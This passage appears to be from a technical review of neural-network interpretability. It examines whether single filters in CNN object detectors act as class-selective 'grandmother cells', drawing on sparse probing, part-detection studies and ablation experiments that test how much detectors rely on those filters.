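Language-model researchers now use much the same method, which they call "sparse probing". A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's internal values, and a *k*-sparse probe uses at most *k* of those values. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports such probes for more than 100 properties of text, such as whether it is in French, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

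Two methods improve on the one-step ranking. Adaptive thresholding removes low-weight neurons in stages and retrains the probe after each stage so that the remaining weights can adjust. For small *k*, an optimisation algorithm can prove that no other choice of *k* neurons, among those that pass an initial screening, fits the training data better. This makes it less likely that a high neuron count is the result of a poor search.

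One of their examples closely resembles the cat filters at the start of this section. Three neurons in an early layer fire on the phrase "social security" and mostly do not fire when only one of the two words appears. Each also fires on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". But the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, and the sum of the three responses separates "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

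When one neuron does badly and several do well, there are at least three possible explanations:

- Superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over neurons that also serve unrelated features, as with "social security".
- A union, in which separate neurons detect different kinds of the same thing. Athletes, for example, might activate a football neuron or a baseball neuron.
- An intersection, in which each neuron detects one property and the class requires all of them, such as being alive, female and a footballer.

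Gurnee and colleagues suggest checking which neurons fire together. In a union, each example activates only one of them. This distinguishes a union from superposition, but not superposition from an intersection, since all the neurons fire in both. The car group looks most like an intersection, because the tail, window and head are distinct parts of one object, and *P* lies where all three responses are high.

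*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured how well intersections of sparse autoencoder units identify a class. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to represent another network's internal values as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. The score is F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Requiring five units to be active together raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768 for photographs of tench, a kind of fish, but requiring three raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590 for one-star restaurant and shop reviews. An intersection loses recall when its units respond to different portions of a class, as CPM would if one filter responded to a car's front and another to its rear.

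Small groups of sparse-autoencoder units also need comparison with a good alternative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built probes from the 16 or 128 units whose mean responses differed most between two classes of text, and compared these probes with ordinary classifiers trained on the model's activations, over 113 tasks. When they added the sparse-autoencoder probes to the options and selected the best performer on validation data for each task, a sparse-autoencoder probe was chosen for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data was slightly lower than with the ordinary classifiers alone. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the same 113 tasks to compare newer methods by their best single unit and best five units.

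Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooled responses. Their probes beat the ordinary classifiers in 2.2% of comparisons when they used only the last token (word or word fragment) of each text. Taking each unit's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when the ordinary classifiers could also use the whole text, so much of the apparent gain came from the extra text.

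High scores can also depend on a narrow test set. One unit identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. Another unit distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended with a full stop more often.

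## What the scores found in trained detectors

Agrawal and colleagues ranked the conv5 filters by AP for each PASCAL class and plotted precision against recall for the five best. They found grandmother-cell-like filters for only a few classes, including bicycles, people, cars and cats. For most classes, precision falls steeply even at modest recall, so the best filter ranks some members of the class near the top but mixes the rest with other objects.

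Agrawal and colleagues set no minimum AP for calling a filter grandmother-cell-like, so another reader of the same curves might count different filters. Televisions are a borderline case. After fine-tuning, a classifier needs two filters to reach half of its full performance on televisions and 20 to reach 90%, the same numbers as for cats, but they don't include televisions among their examples of classes with such filters.

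Xu and colleagues later credited this work with confirming that grandmother-cell-like features exist, although Agrawal and colleagues themselves stressed how few there are.

### Selectivity from layer to layer

Using label entropy, Agrawal and colleagues found that class selectivity increases from layer 1 to layer 7, both before and after fine-tuning.

Part of that increase may come from how the score labels cells. Its main version counts a cell as "dog" even if the cell covers only the grass in the corner of a dog's box. The early layers have many such cells, each covering a small patch, whereas a unit in fc6 or fc7 has a single value for the whole region.

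Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Before fine-tuning the network, they trained linear classifiers on the full output of each layer and measured mAP on PASCAL classification. The mAP was 24.4 for conv1, 54.2 for conv4, 65.6 for conv5 and 74.3 for fc7. Class information becomes easier to extract with depth, but a whole layer can improve without any single filter becoming more selective.

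Agrawal and colleagues also report that fine-tuning significantly changes the entropy of only fc6 and fc7. Their supplementary results complicate this claim. The table gives the percentage by which fine-tuning lowered the entropy score, so a positive number means that filters became more selective.

| Layer | Cells counted separately, most selective 10% of filters | One pooled response, most selective 10% | One pooled response, all filters |
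|---|---|---|---|
| conv4 | −0.54 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| conv5 | 0.97 | 4.87 | 1.62 |
| fc6 | 6.52 | 6.52 | 2.64 |
| fc7 | 5.17 | 5.17 | 0.44 |

With pooled responses, fine-tuning changed the most selective conv5 filters almost as much as the most selective fc7 units, and it changed conv5 as a whole more than fc7. This is the relevant comparison for AP, GCM and CPM, which all use pooled responses here. It suggests that fine-tuning makes conv5 filters somewhat more class-specific.

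The change in conv5 had little effect on detection when training data were scarce. Fine-tuning the whole network raised mAP from 45.5 to 54.1, and updating only fc6 and fc7 raised it to 53.3. The difference was larger with about three times as many training boxes, when mAP was 59.2 for the whole network and 56.0 for fc6 and fc7 alone.

### Group scores for twenty classes

Xu and colleagues computed the CPM of the five best conv5 filters for each class, in CaffeNet and in VGG_M_1024.

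| Class | CaffeNet | VGG_M_1024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.92 | 0.95 | +0.03 |
| Person | 0.89 | 0.91 | +0.02 |
| Cat | 0.70 | 0.86 | +0.16 |
| Aeroplane | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.03 |
| Dog | 0.66 | 0.77 | +0.11 |
| Television | 0.63 | 0.68 | +0.05 |
| Horse | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.19 |
| Train | 0.57 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Bicycle | 0.54 | 0.60 | +0.06 |
| Boat | 0.51 | 0.61 | +0.10 |
| Sheep | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.02 |
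| Motorbike | 0.46 | 0.49 | +0.03 |
| Potted plant | 0.45 | 0.67 | +0.22 |
| Sofa | 0.36 | 0.46 | +0.10 |
| Dining table | 0.33 | 0.55 | +0.22 |
| Cow | 0.31 | 0.47 | +0.16 |
| Bus | 0.30 | 0.49 | +0.19 |
| Bird | 0.27 | 0.59 | +0.32 |
| Chair | 0.23 | 0.50 | +0.27 |
| Bottle | 0.21 | 0.37 | +0.16 |

Cars, people and cats have the highest scores in both networks, and all three are on Agrawal and colleagues' short list. This agreement is reassuring because the two teams used different detectors and scores. Bicycles, the only other class on that list, rank only ninth in both networks, possibly because bicycle filters tend to respond to wheels, which would place motorbikes close to the joint maximum too.

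Even the lowest scores are probably better than chance. CaffeNet's score of 0.21 for bottles means that 42 of the 200 regions were bottles, whereas a class that made up 3% of all regions would account for about six of the 200 by chance.

VGG_M_1024 scores higher than CaffeNet for 18 of the 20 classes, with an average of 0.60 compared with 0.51. Both networks have five convolutional layers, although Xu and colleagues take the result as further evidence that deeper networks learn better features. VGG_M_1024 is wider, and it combines all its filters from one layer to the next, whereas CaffeNet divides them into two groups, a workaround for the limited memory of graphics processors at the time. Either difference could explain the scores.

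Each score is based on 200 regions, so a difference of up to about 0.10 could be sampling error. Seven of the 18 increases are 0.06 or less. The score for horses fell by well over 0.10 and the score for trains by about 0.10, but Xu and colleagues don't comment on either fall. They also give only one set of scores per network, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary if they trained the same network again.

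A wider layer could have a higher CPM because it has more filters to choose from, even if its average filter were no better. The five best of 256 filters are the top 2% of the layer, while the five best of 512 are the top 1%. If both layers had the same mixture of good and bad filters, the larger one would usually have a better top five, which would still help the detector.

Xu and colleagues' main example of VGG_M_1024's superiority is bottles, for which they report two grandmother-cell-like filters in VGG_M_1024 and none in CaffeNet. Yet bottles have the lowest CPM in both networks. In VGG_M_1024, 126 of the 200 regions closest to the joint maximum don't show a bottle. Perhaps the other three filters in the group lower the score, or perhaps the two aren't as specific as Xu and colleagues suggest. Separate CPM scores for the two filters would help settle this, but the article doesn't include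 them.

### A census of conv5 filters

Xu and colleagues also sorted every conv5 filter in both networks into four categories.

| Filter separates | CaffeNet (256 filters) | VGG_M_1024 (512 filters) |
|---|---|---|
| One class from the rest | 28 (10.9%) | 46 (9.0%) |
| Several classes from the rest, and from one another | 36 (14.1%) | 48 (9.4%) |
| Several classes from the rest, but not from one another | 28 (10.9%) | 39 (7.6%) |
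| None of these | 164 (64.1%) | 379 (74.0%) |

They conclude that VGG_M_1024's features tend to be more discriminative and that it has more features resembling grandmother cells. The filter counts support only the second claim. VGG_M_1024 has 18 more single-class filters than CaffeNet, but it has twice as many filters altogether, and at CaffeNet's rate it would have 56 single-class filters instead of 46. The share of single-class filters is 10.9% in CaffeNet and 9.0% in VGG_M_1024, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The combined share of the three class-related categories falls further, from about 36% to 26%.

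So a typical VGG_M_1024 filter is, if anything, less class-specific than a typical CaffeNet filter. This is consistent with the higher CPM scores if the wider layer has more filters from which to pick five good ones.

The census also has several internal inconsistencies:

- Filter 142, the dog filter that Xu and colleagues use to introduce grandmother-cell-like features, is not among the 28 single-class filters. They list it as shared between classes, although their text cites the same dog example to define the single-class category.
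- Filter 132, which has the best published GCM (0.05), is also on the shared list.
- Filter 178 appears on both shared lists, which are supposed to be mutually exclusive. If it counts once, the "none of these" category for CaffeNet should contain 165 filters.
- The article's final summary swaps the definitions of the two shared categories. It describes "shared and distinctive" filters as unable to tell their classes apart, and "shared and not distinctive" filters as able to. The earlier discussion and the lists themselves use the opposite meanings, which also match the names, and the table above follows them.

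The swapped definitions are easy to correct, but the dog filter raises a bigger doubt. Xu and colleagues present six CaffeNet filters (7, 132, 142, 178, 205 and 246) as examples of grandmother-cell-like features, and three of them are on the shared lists. Filter 142 may respond mainly to dogs and somewhat to cats, so either label could be reasonable depending on the cut-off. But the article doesn't give a cut-off, and the census doesn't list the class each filter prefers. The counts of 28 and 46 are therefore rough, and a slightly different rule could change them considerably.

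About two-thirds of CaffeNet's filters fall outside the class-related categories. Filter 214 responds to mesh-like textures, and its curves hardly separate any of the twenty classes. Filter 45 apparently responds to green, and filter 51 to blurred backgrounds.

### Dishes, skies, wheels and ears

Some filters separate a class by responding to things that usually accompany it. Xu and colleagues call these filters "context features". They describe a group of three CaffeNet filters for dining tables that respond to dishes, cups and elliptical outlines. Three other filters, for aeroplanes, respond to blue or grey, the usual colours behind an aeroplane.

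A filter that responds to dishes can score well for tables without responding to any part of a table, because the dishes are inside the table's bounding box.

The groups are only moderately pure. The dining-table group has a CPM of 0.36 (72 tables among 200 regions), and the aeroplane group has a CPM of 0.61 (122 aeroplanes among 200). The five best filters for dining tables score 0.33, slightly less than the group of three, so adding filters can lower CPM.

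Of the three filters that respond to blue or grey, Xu and colleagues list filter 56 as specific to one class and filter 164 as shared, and they leave filter 206 off all the class-related lists. They also count the dish filter as single-class. "Single-class" in their census therefore means only that a filter separates one PASCAL class from the other nineteen in this set of photographs. If PASCAL had a class for kites, filter 56 might well no longer count as single-class.

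Xu and colleagues argue that context filters explain how Fast R-CNN became so much better at finding tables and chairs. The older deformable part model had an AP below 18% for both classes, while Fast R-CNN reached 40.7% for one and 67.9% for the other. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the two detectors differ in almost every respect. They could have compared scores for bare tables and laid tables, or painted over the dishes and run the detector again.

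The evidence for what each filter responds to is also indirect, because Xu and colleagues identified the dishes and the sky from the nine whole photographs that activated each filter most strongly. They used a deconvolution network, which traces a response back to the pixels that caused it, so "dishes" is probably a fair description. But this can't confirm that the filter responds to dishes inside the object boxes used to compute its score.

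The two measurements can disagree, as they do for filter 216, a wheel filter. Its top nine photographs show wheels of bicycles, motorbikes and cars. Its response curves, which come from object boxes, separate bicycles and motorbikes from other classes but separate cars much less well. The filter also doesn't separate bicycles from motorbikes well.

Filter 141 responds to the ears of cats, dogs and horses. Xu and colleagues report that its responses to the three classes fall in different ranges, so it can separate them with small decision errors. However, each error comes from comparing one class with the other nineteen combined. If cats and dogs together made up 8% of the regions without a horse, a filter that responded identically to cats, dogs and horses, and to nothing else, would have a false-positive rate of only 8% for horses. All three errors can therefore be small even if the filter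 can't tell a horse from a cat. Testing whether it can would require comparing pairs of classes directly.

### Do filters detect parts of objects?

Conv5 filters seem to respond to parts, such as tails, wheels and ears, more often than to whole objects. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using a version of AlexNet that Girshick and colleagues had fine-tuned for detection. The test covered 105 parts from 16 classes in PASCAL-Part, a dataset in which annotators outlined parts such as wheels, heads and wings.

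Each filter served as a part detector. Every local peak in its feature map counted as a detection, scored by the response there. Because the receptive field at conv5 covers most of an object, a correction trained for each filter and part shifted and resized the detection's rectangle to fit the part. A detection was correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real part was at least 0.4.

They also combined filters by pooling their detections. They searched for a good combination for each part with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates. The final combinations contained about 19 filters on average.

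| Conv5 filters used for each part | mAP over 105 parts |
|---|---|
| Best single filter, without the box correction | 6.1 |
| Best single filter | 19.0 |
| Filters with the highest individual AP, combined | 18.8 |
| Combination found by the genetic algorithm | 24.2 |
| All 256 filters | 9.2 |

Combining the filters with the highest individual scores was no better than using the best one alone. Those filters often detect the same view of a part, so each addition brings more false positives and few new detections. The genetic algorithm found filters that complement one another, and 57% of its choices were not among the top individual filters. Xu and colleagues' method picks a group from the filters that do best individually, so it may miss such combinations.

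Pooling the detections of all 256 filters gives a low score because it adds many false positives from irrelevant filters, which a trained classifier would give small or negative weights. The low score therefore doesn't mean that conv5 lacks information about parts.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues say that a part "emerges" if its best combination has an AP above 30%. By this criterion, 34 of the 105 parts emerge in conv5. They call this number modest because they had made the test easy. They used the network's training images and looked for each part only inside boxes of the right class, so they did not test a cow-head detector on cars, for example.

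Even 34 may be too high. The box correction helps most with parts that fill a large, predictable portion of the object, and a filter hardly needs to recognise these parts to score well on them. A comparison with the first layer, whose filters respond to edges and colours, shows this.

| Part | AP of best conv1 filter | AP of best conv5 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
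| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 |

With the correction, a single edge or colour filter passes the 30% mark for bottle bodies and for the torsos of horses and cows, so high scores for those parts are weak evidence that conv5 has filters for them. The evidence is much stronger for heads and wheels, where conv5 scores far higher than conv1. For people's heads, the genetic algorithm selected just one filter because adding others didn't help.

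Filters generally detected small parts poorly. Across parts, AP had a correlation of 0.7 with relative size, and even the best combinations of filters reached an AP of only 7.0 for aeroplane engines and 2.6 for people's feet.

The results improve if false positives are ignored. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination of filters then finds more than half of all instances. Many filters therefore respond fairly reliably to a part but also to many other things, like a dog filter that fires on most dogs and many cats.

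Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the effect of depth, which Xu and colleagues could not do with their two networks. When both networks had learned only to classify ImageNet photographs, combinations of filters from the last convolutional layer reached an mAP of 22.1 for VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers, and 23.2 for AlexNet, so depth alone brought no improvement. After training for detection, VGG16 scored 26.1 and AlexNet 24.2, a difference that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute to VGG16's better performance as a detector.

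### What human annotators recognised

PASCAL-Part omits many parts, such as car door handles, so a filter could detect a part the dataset doesn't include. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore asked two expert annotators to look at the filters directly. For each combination of the 256 filters and 16 classes, an annotator saw the ten objects of that class that activated the filter most, with the active areas highlighted. If at least seven of the ten areas showed the same thing, the annotator named it.

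On average, the annotators linked 7% of filters (about 18) to a part of a given class, 3% to background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% to something else, mainly colours, textures, fragments of parts or several parts together. They saw no consistent pattern in 78%.

The 7% is an average per class, so a filter that doesn't respond to parts of one class may respond to parts of another. If every class had a different set of 18 filters, the 16 sets would together cover the whole layer. One filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats, so it would count as a part filter for three classes even though it doesn't detect any one kind of part.

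The annotators gave the same type of answer to 79% of the questions they both saw. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues call this high, but because most answers were "no", two people answering at random in the same overall proportions would agree about 62% of the time. The actual agreement is better than chance but leaves a fair amount of room for personal judgement.

By the human test, 59 of the 105 annotated parts emerge, compared with 34 by AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues explain that the human test is easier because it uses only ten strong responses per class, whereas AP also counts every missed part and false positive. They suggest that earlier researchers overestimated how many filters detect parts because those researchers also looked at only a few strong responses.

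Background filters responded similarly across classes. For example, a filter that responded to grass did so for most classes that people photograph outdoors. This makes it less likely that a filter for blue or grey is specific to aeroplanes, as Xu and colleagues' census implies filter 56 is, although the two teams trained their networks separately.

Dravid and colleagues have since automated this kind of judgement for newer vision models, though not for detectors. They show GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, a neuron's most activating images with the active areas marked, and ask whether one visual feature explains them all. Their prompt allows patterns that have no easy name, so their test is more lenient than one in which the annotator has to name the pattern. Both tests have the weakness of relying on the top-ranked images.

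### Newer detectors

Detectors have changed a great deal since these experiments. Faster R-CNN replaced selective search with a small network that proposes regions. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") has no separate proposal stage. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey, describes YOLO as dividing the image into a grid and predicting boxes and class probabilities for every cell in a single pass. DETR uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict a set of objects directly.

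A non-exhaustive search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that score the class selectivity of single filters in YOLO, Faster R-CNN or DETR. The measurement would be straightforward, even in a detector without a region-pooling layer, because an experimenter can lay a ground-truth box over any feature map and take each filter's maximum inside it. Without such scores, there is no good basis for assuming that the proportions in CaffeNet hold for current detectors.

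*ChannelExplorer* (2025) presents a tool for viewing how well individual channels separate classes, though in image classifiers rather than detectors. In a late layer of the classifier Inception V3, it shows channels that activate sporadically for all classes and respond mostly to the wrong parts of the image, such as the border. These channels resemble the filters that Xu and colleagues could not tie to any class.

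*YOLO-DS* (2026), which studies a detector, reports that neither the mean nor the maximum of a channel's response is enough to distinguish small objects, large objects, mixtures of sizes and plain background. These are not object classes such as dogs and cars. The paper proposes using the mean together with the difference between the maximum and the mean. Adding this difference to a selectivity test would help show whether a filter's high maximum comes from one strong response in a small area or from activity across a large object.

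*Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* measures class separation in newer detectors using many channels at once. It represents each object by a vector of weights over a layer's channels and tests how well the vectors separate categories. For people in YOLOv5, mAP at a cut-off of five was 0.76 in a middle layer, 0.86 in a deeper one and 0.68 in the last layer tested. For vehicles in DETR, the values were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.39. Separation peaked before the last layer tested in both cases, whereas Agrawal and colleagues found that selectivity kept rising up to fc7. The scores are too different to compare directly, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that the last layer is always the best place to look for class-specific filters.

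*Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023) compares how YOLOv5, SSD (another single-pass detector) and Faster R-CNN represent concepts. Its test images show one to five fragments of a concept pasted onto random noise, without the usual surroundings. These images would also be useful for testing single filters. A filter that responded to aeroplane boxes but not to aeroplane fragments on noise would probably be detecting sky.

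The closest later parallel to the context filters is *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022), which covers YOLOv5 and YOLOv6. The method traces a detector's output for one object back through the network to find which concepts contributed to it and where they appear in the image. It then computes a context score, which measures how much each concept relates to the background rather than the object. In one example, a "vertical bar" concept responded to the hurdle in a picture of a horse and rider.

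The method starts from the detector's output because a filter's strong response doesn't show whether the network uses it. A filter that responds strongly in a picture of a horse may be responding to the rider, or the later layers may not use its response.

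## Whether the network depends on its selective filters

A filter can separate a class perfectly and still have no effect on the detector's output. Suppose filters *A* and *B* both respond with 5 to every dog and 0 to everything else, filter *C* responds with 3 to every region, and the detector's score for "dog" is 2*A* + 0*B* + *C*. Ablation means setting one filter's output to zero and running the network again on the same images.

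| Filter set to zero | Score for dogs | Score for other regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 3 |
| A | 3 | 3 |
| B | 13 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

A and B are equally selective, but only A helps the network recognise dogs. Ablating C also changes the score for dogs, although C contains no information about dogs and the gap between the scores for dogs and other regions stays at 10. An experimenter who looked only at the scores for dogs would think C helps to recognise them.

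Xu and colleagues did no ablations, but their filter 35 shows that a filter can respond to a pattern even when the next layer barely uses its output. Filter 35 responds to parallel vertical patterns, and its responses fall in the same range for all twenty classes, so it isn't class-selective. Xu and colleagues report no example of filter B, a selective filter that the network doesn't use.

Small weights are only indirect evidence, since large responses can offset them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) tests the link between weight size and importance. It ranks every weight in a network by absolute value, divides the ranking into intervals, and measures how much each interval contributes to accuracy, partly by removing weights and retraining.

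### Removing conv5 filters from a detector

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested use directly, in the AlexNet detector whose filters they had matched to object parts. For each of 16 classes, they recorded the network's score for the correct class on every image of that class. They then set one conv5 filter's whole feature map to zero and recorded the scores again. The importance of filter *j* for the class is the average drop,

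*δ*ⱼ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢⱼ),

where *s*ᵢ is the original score for image *i*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the score without filter *j*, and *n* is the number of images. They called a filter "discriminative" for a class if its *δ* was more than twice the standard deviation of *δ* over all 256 filters. Seven filters passed for cars, and the average over the 16 classes was nine.

The count of nine is weak evidence by itself, because this rule nearly always selects a small minority of filters. About six would pass even if the 256 values were Gaussian noise centred on zero. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they removed whole groups of filters at once.

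| Filters set to zero | Mean score for the correct class | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.2 | – |
| The discriminative filters (about 9) | 20.6 | 48.6 |
| All the others (about 247) | 40.4 | 28.8 |

Removing nine filters lowers the score more than removing the other 247. The drop is about 5.4 points per filter for the nine and 0.12 for the rest. The two total drops add up to more than the original score, so part of the score seems to depend on filters from both groups. Still, the nine alone keep 58% of the original score, even though the later layers were not retrained after the other filters were removed.

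The measure has the weakness that filter C illustrates. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues averaged only over images of the class, so they didn't measure whether removing a filter also lowered the "car" scores of buses. A filter that raised the car score for everything would count as discriminative for cars. Computing the detector's average precision before and after each ablation would correct this, because average precision falls only if cars move down the ranking relative to other things.

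They also concluded that the network relies on a few filters "specialized to each class", with little sharing between classes, because the 16 lists contained 105 different filters. But 16 random lists of nine filters would contain about 112 different ones, so the real lists overlap slightly more than expected by chance. The overlap is low mostly because the lists are short, as it was for Agrawal and colleagues' lists of 50.

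What the important filters respond to is more informative. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked up their annotators' earlier answers for the discriminative filters.

| Annotators' answer | All conv5 filters | Discriminative filters |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Another consistent pattern | 10% | 30% |
| No consistent pattern | 78% | 18% |

About four of the nine filters for a typical class respond to a recognisable part, and most of the "other" patterns are pieces of parts or combinations of parts. The important filters for bicycles respond mainly to wheels, some only to part of the wheel, such as the bottom. For cats, most respond to the head, and for horses, to the body and legs.

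Background filters are hardly more common among the important filters than in the layer as a whole. This counts somewhat against the idea that detectors rely heavily on context filters, such as those for the sky behind aeroplanes, though a detector trained differently might use them more. The experiment can't show whether the detector relies on the dish filters, because dining tables were not among the 16 classes.

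Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also tested the intact network on images in which they had blacked out one part of the object. Hiding the doors or wheels lowered the score most for cars, while hiding the windows lowered it most for buses. The parts whose removal lowered scores most also tended to be those that conv5 filters detected best. Both this result and the filter ablations indicate that this detector often uses the filters that respond to parts, although blacking out a part leaves its outline visible and adds an unnatural-looking patch.

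### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues compared a filter's importance with its class selectivity, a comparison missing from those measurements. They used three networks that classify whole images: a network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In a convolutional network, they counted a whole feature map as one unit. The loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They then compared the rise in loss with the unit's selectivity index, which contrasts its mean response to its preferred class with its mean response to the other classes.

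If networks depended most on their selective units, the two rankings would agree. In the digit network the rank correlation was only 0.095, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective units was also no more harmful than ablating unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them might mislead people trying to understand a network.

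The negative correlation between selectivity and importance may be misleading because it pools all the layers. Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, and ablations do more damage in early layers. Those two facts alone would produce a negative correlation, even if selectivity and importance were unrelated within every layer. When Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each layer, most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. The later layers, which are the relevant comparison for conv5, showed no relationship.

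A further difference is batch normalisation, a training method that adjusts each unit's responses to a common mean and spread within each batch of images. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks by default. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it, the networks with it had far fewer highly selective units and were more robust when many units were removed. CaffeNet has no batch normalisation in conv5, so it may depend more on its selective filters than their batch-normalised networks do.

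The results also depend on using zero as the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues tried replacing each feature map with its average over the training images, which preserves the typical level of activity, and found that this harmed the CIFAR-10 network significantly more than zero did. One likely reason is that rectified units are often at zero anyway, so the next layer has often received that value during training. But zero is unusual for an unselective unit that is active on nearly every image, so setting it to zero may cause errors both by removing information and by giving the next layer an unfamiliar input.

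### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that an overall measure hides most of the damage. They repeated the ablations in AlexNet and an 18-layer network, trained on either ImageNet or Places (photographs of 365 kinds of scene). They recorded accuracy for each class separately.

The main example is unit 115 in conv5 of the AlexNet trained on scenes, which responds to beds. Ablating it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 points for bedrooms. Ablating another unit, which responds to waterfalls, reduced accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Because overall accuracy is the average of 365 class accuracies, a loss of 50 points in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

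The same arithmetic limits what Morcos and colleagues could have found. A unit with a selectivity index of 1 responds to one class and outputs zero for all other images, so setting it to zero changes nothing for them. With 1,000 equally common classes, removing the unit can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, even if the network then fails on every image of the preferred class. This limit doesn't apply to a unit that responds to every class. Overall accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether selective units matter, and a weak or negative correlation with it is roughly what we should expect.

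Zhou and colleagues measured a unit's importance by the largest drop in accuracy that removing it caused for any class. More than half the units in conv5 of the scene network caused a drop of over 10 points for some class. By this measure, the relationship reversed. Removing more selective units reduced accuracy more for the worst-affected class, though it still reduced overall accuracy less.

However, taking the largest drop among 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because some classes lose accuracy by chance. Places has 200 test images per class. If an ablation gave each image a 5% chance of changing from right to wrong and a 5% chance of changing from wrong to right, average accuracy would stay about the same, but the worst class would typically lose about 7 points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, the worst class would lose about 14. A 50-point drop is much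 larger than either figure, but a 10-point drop on ImageNet could easily be due to chance.

Zhou and colleagues ran a control that largely addresses the concern that picking the worst-affected class for each unit exaggerates the effect of removing it. They applied a random rotation to a layer's responses, which replaces the units with the same number of random mixtures of units, then set one mixture to zero and rotated the responses back. They also picked the worst-affected class for each mixture, but the largest drops were smaller than for real units. This suggests that the concentration of class information in single units is a real feature of these networks.

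Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class would be worst affected by removing a unit, using the unit's selectivity index for every class. They trained it on three copies of the scene network with different random starting weights and tested it on two more. It was right for 38.1% of units, compared with about 0.3% for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity is therefore very informative, but the prediction was still wrong for most units, perhaps because one filter can matter to several classes. The bed unit, for example, can matter to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels.

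Zhou and colleagues tried two other predictors, and the best, a unit's overlap with labelled concepts, reached 38.7%. They say that it "outperforms" the others, but the difference is negligible. AlexNet has 256 conv5 units, so the two test networks had 512 in total, and the percentages correspond to 198 and 195 correct predictions.

Class accuracy also shares a fault with Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' score drop, because it counts only images that belong to the class. If a unit only makes the network more likely to label doubtful images "bedroom", removing it will make the network miss some bedrooms but also stop it from labelling some hotel rooms as bedrooms. Removing a unit did raise the accuracy of some classes. However, Zhou and colleagues describe these gains as slight and find no meaningful connection between the classes that gained and what the unit responds to, which makes it less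 likely that the units in their examples work this way. Counting false positives for the affected class would test this more directly.

Later studies have also compared a unit's own classes with the rest. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) did so in a general-purpose audio model. Zeroing 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than zeroing random neurons. On a second dataset, removing random neurons had smaller effects, scattered across the classes. A group that serves two genres is less strictly class-specific than a grandmother cell, and more like the wheel filter that serves both bicycles and motorbikes.

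*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) tests whether response is the right basis for choosing what to remove. The study describes the hidden units of an image-classifying transformer both by patterns in how strongly they respond and by patterns in how much they contribute to the output. For each class, the researchers ablated the pattern that correlated best with the class and compared the damage to that class with the damage to another class chosen at random. In the later fully connected layers, ablating contribution patterns caused significantly more class-specific damage than ablating response patterns. The comparison used only ten images per class, but the result is what one would expect if some units, like filter B, respond to a class without contributing much to its recognition.

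### When several filters do the same job

Ablating one filter at a time can fail to reveal that the network depends on a selective filter if another filter can substitute for it. Suppose that filters A and B each respond with 5 to dogs, and that the detector reports a dog whenever *A* + *B* is above 3. Removing either one leaves a sum of 5, so the detector still reports dogs and both filters look useless. Removing both makes the detector miss every dog.

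Zhou and colleagues removed units one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units from conv5 of the scene network lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units made almost no difference. These counts of five and ten units are close to the nine filters per class in the detector, which is somewhat reassuring because the two teams used different tasks and measures on the same type of network.

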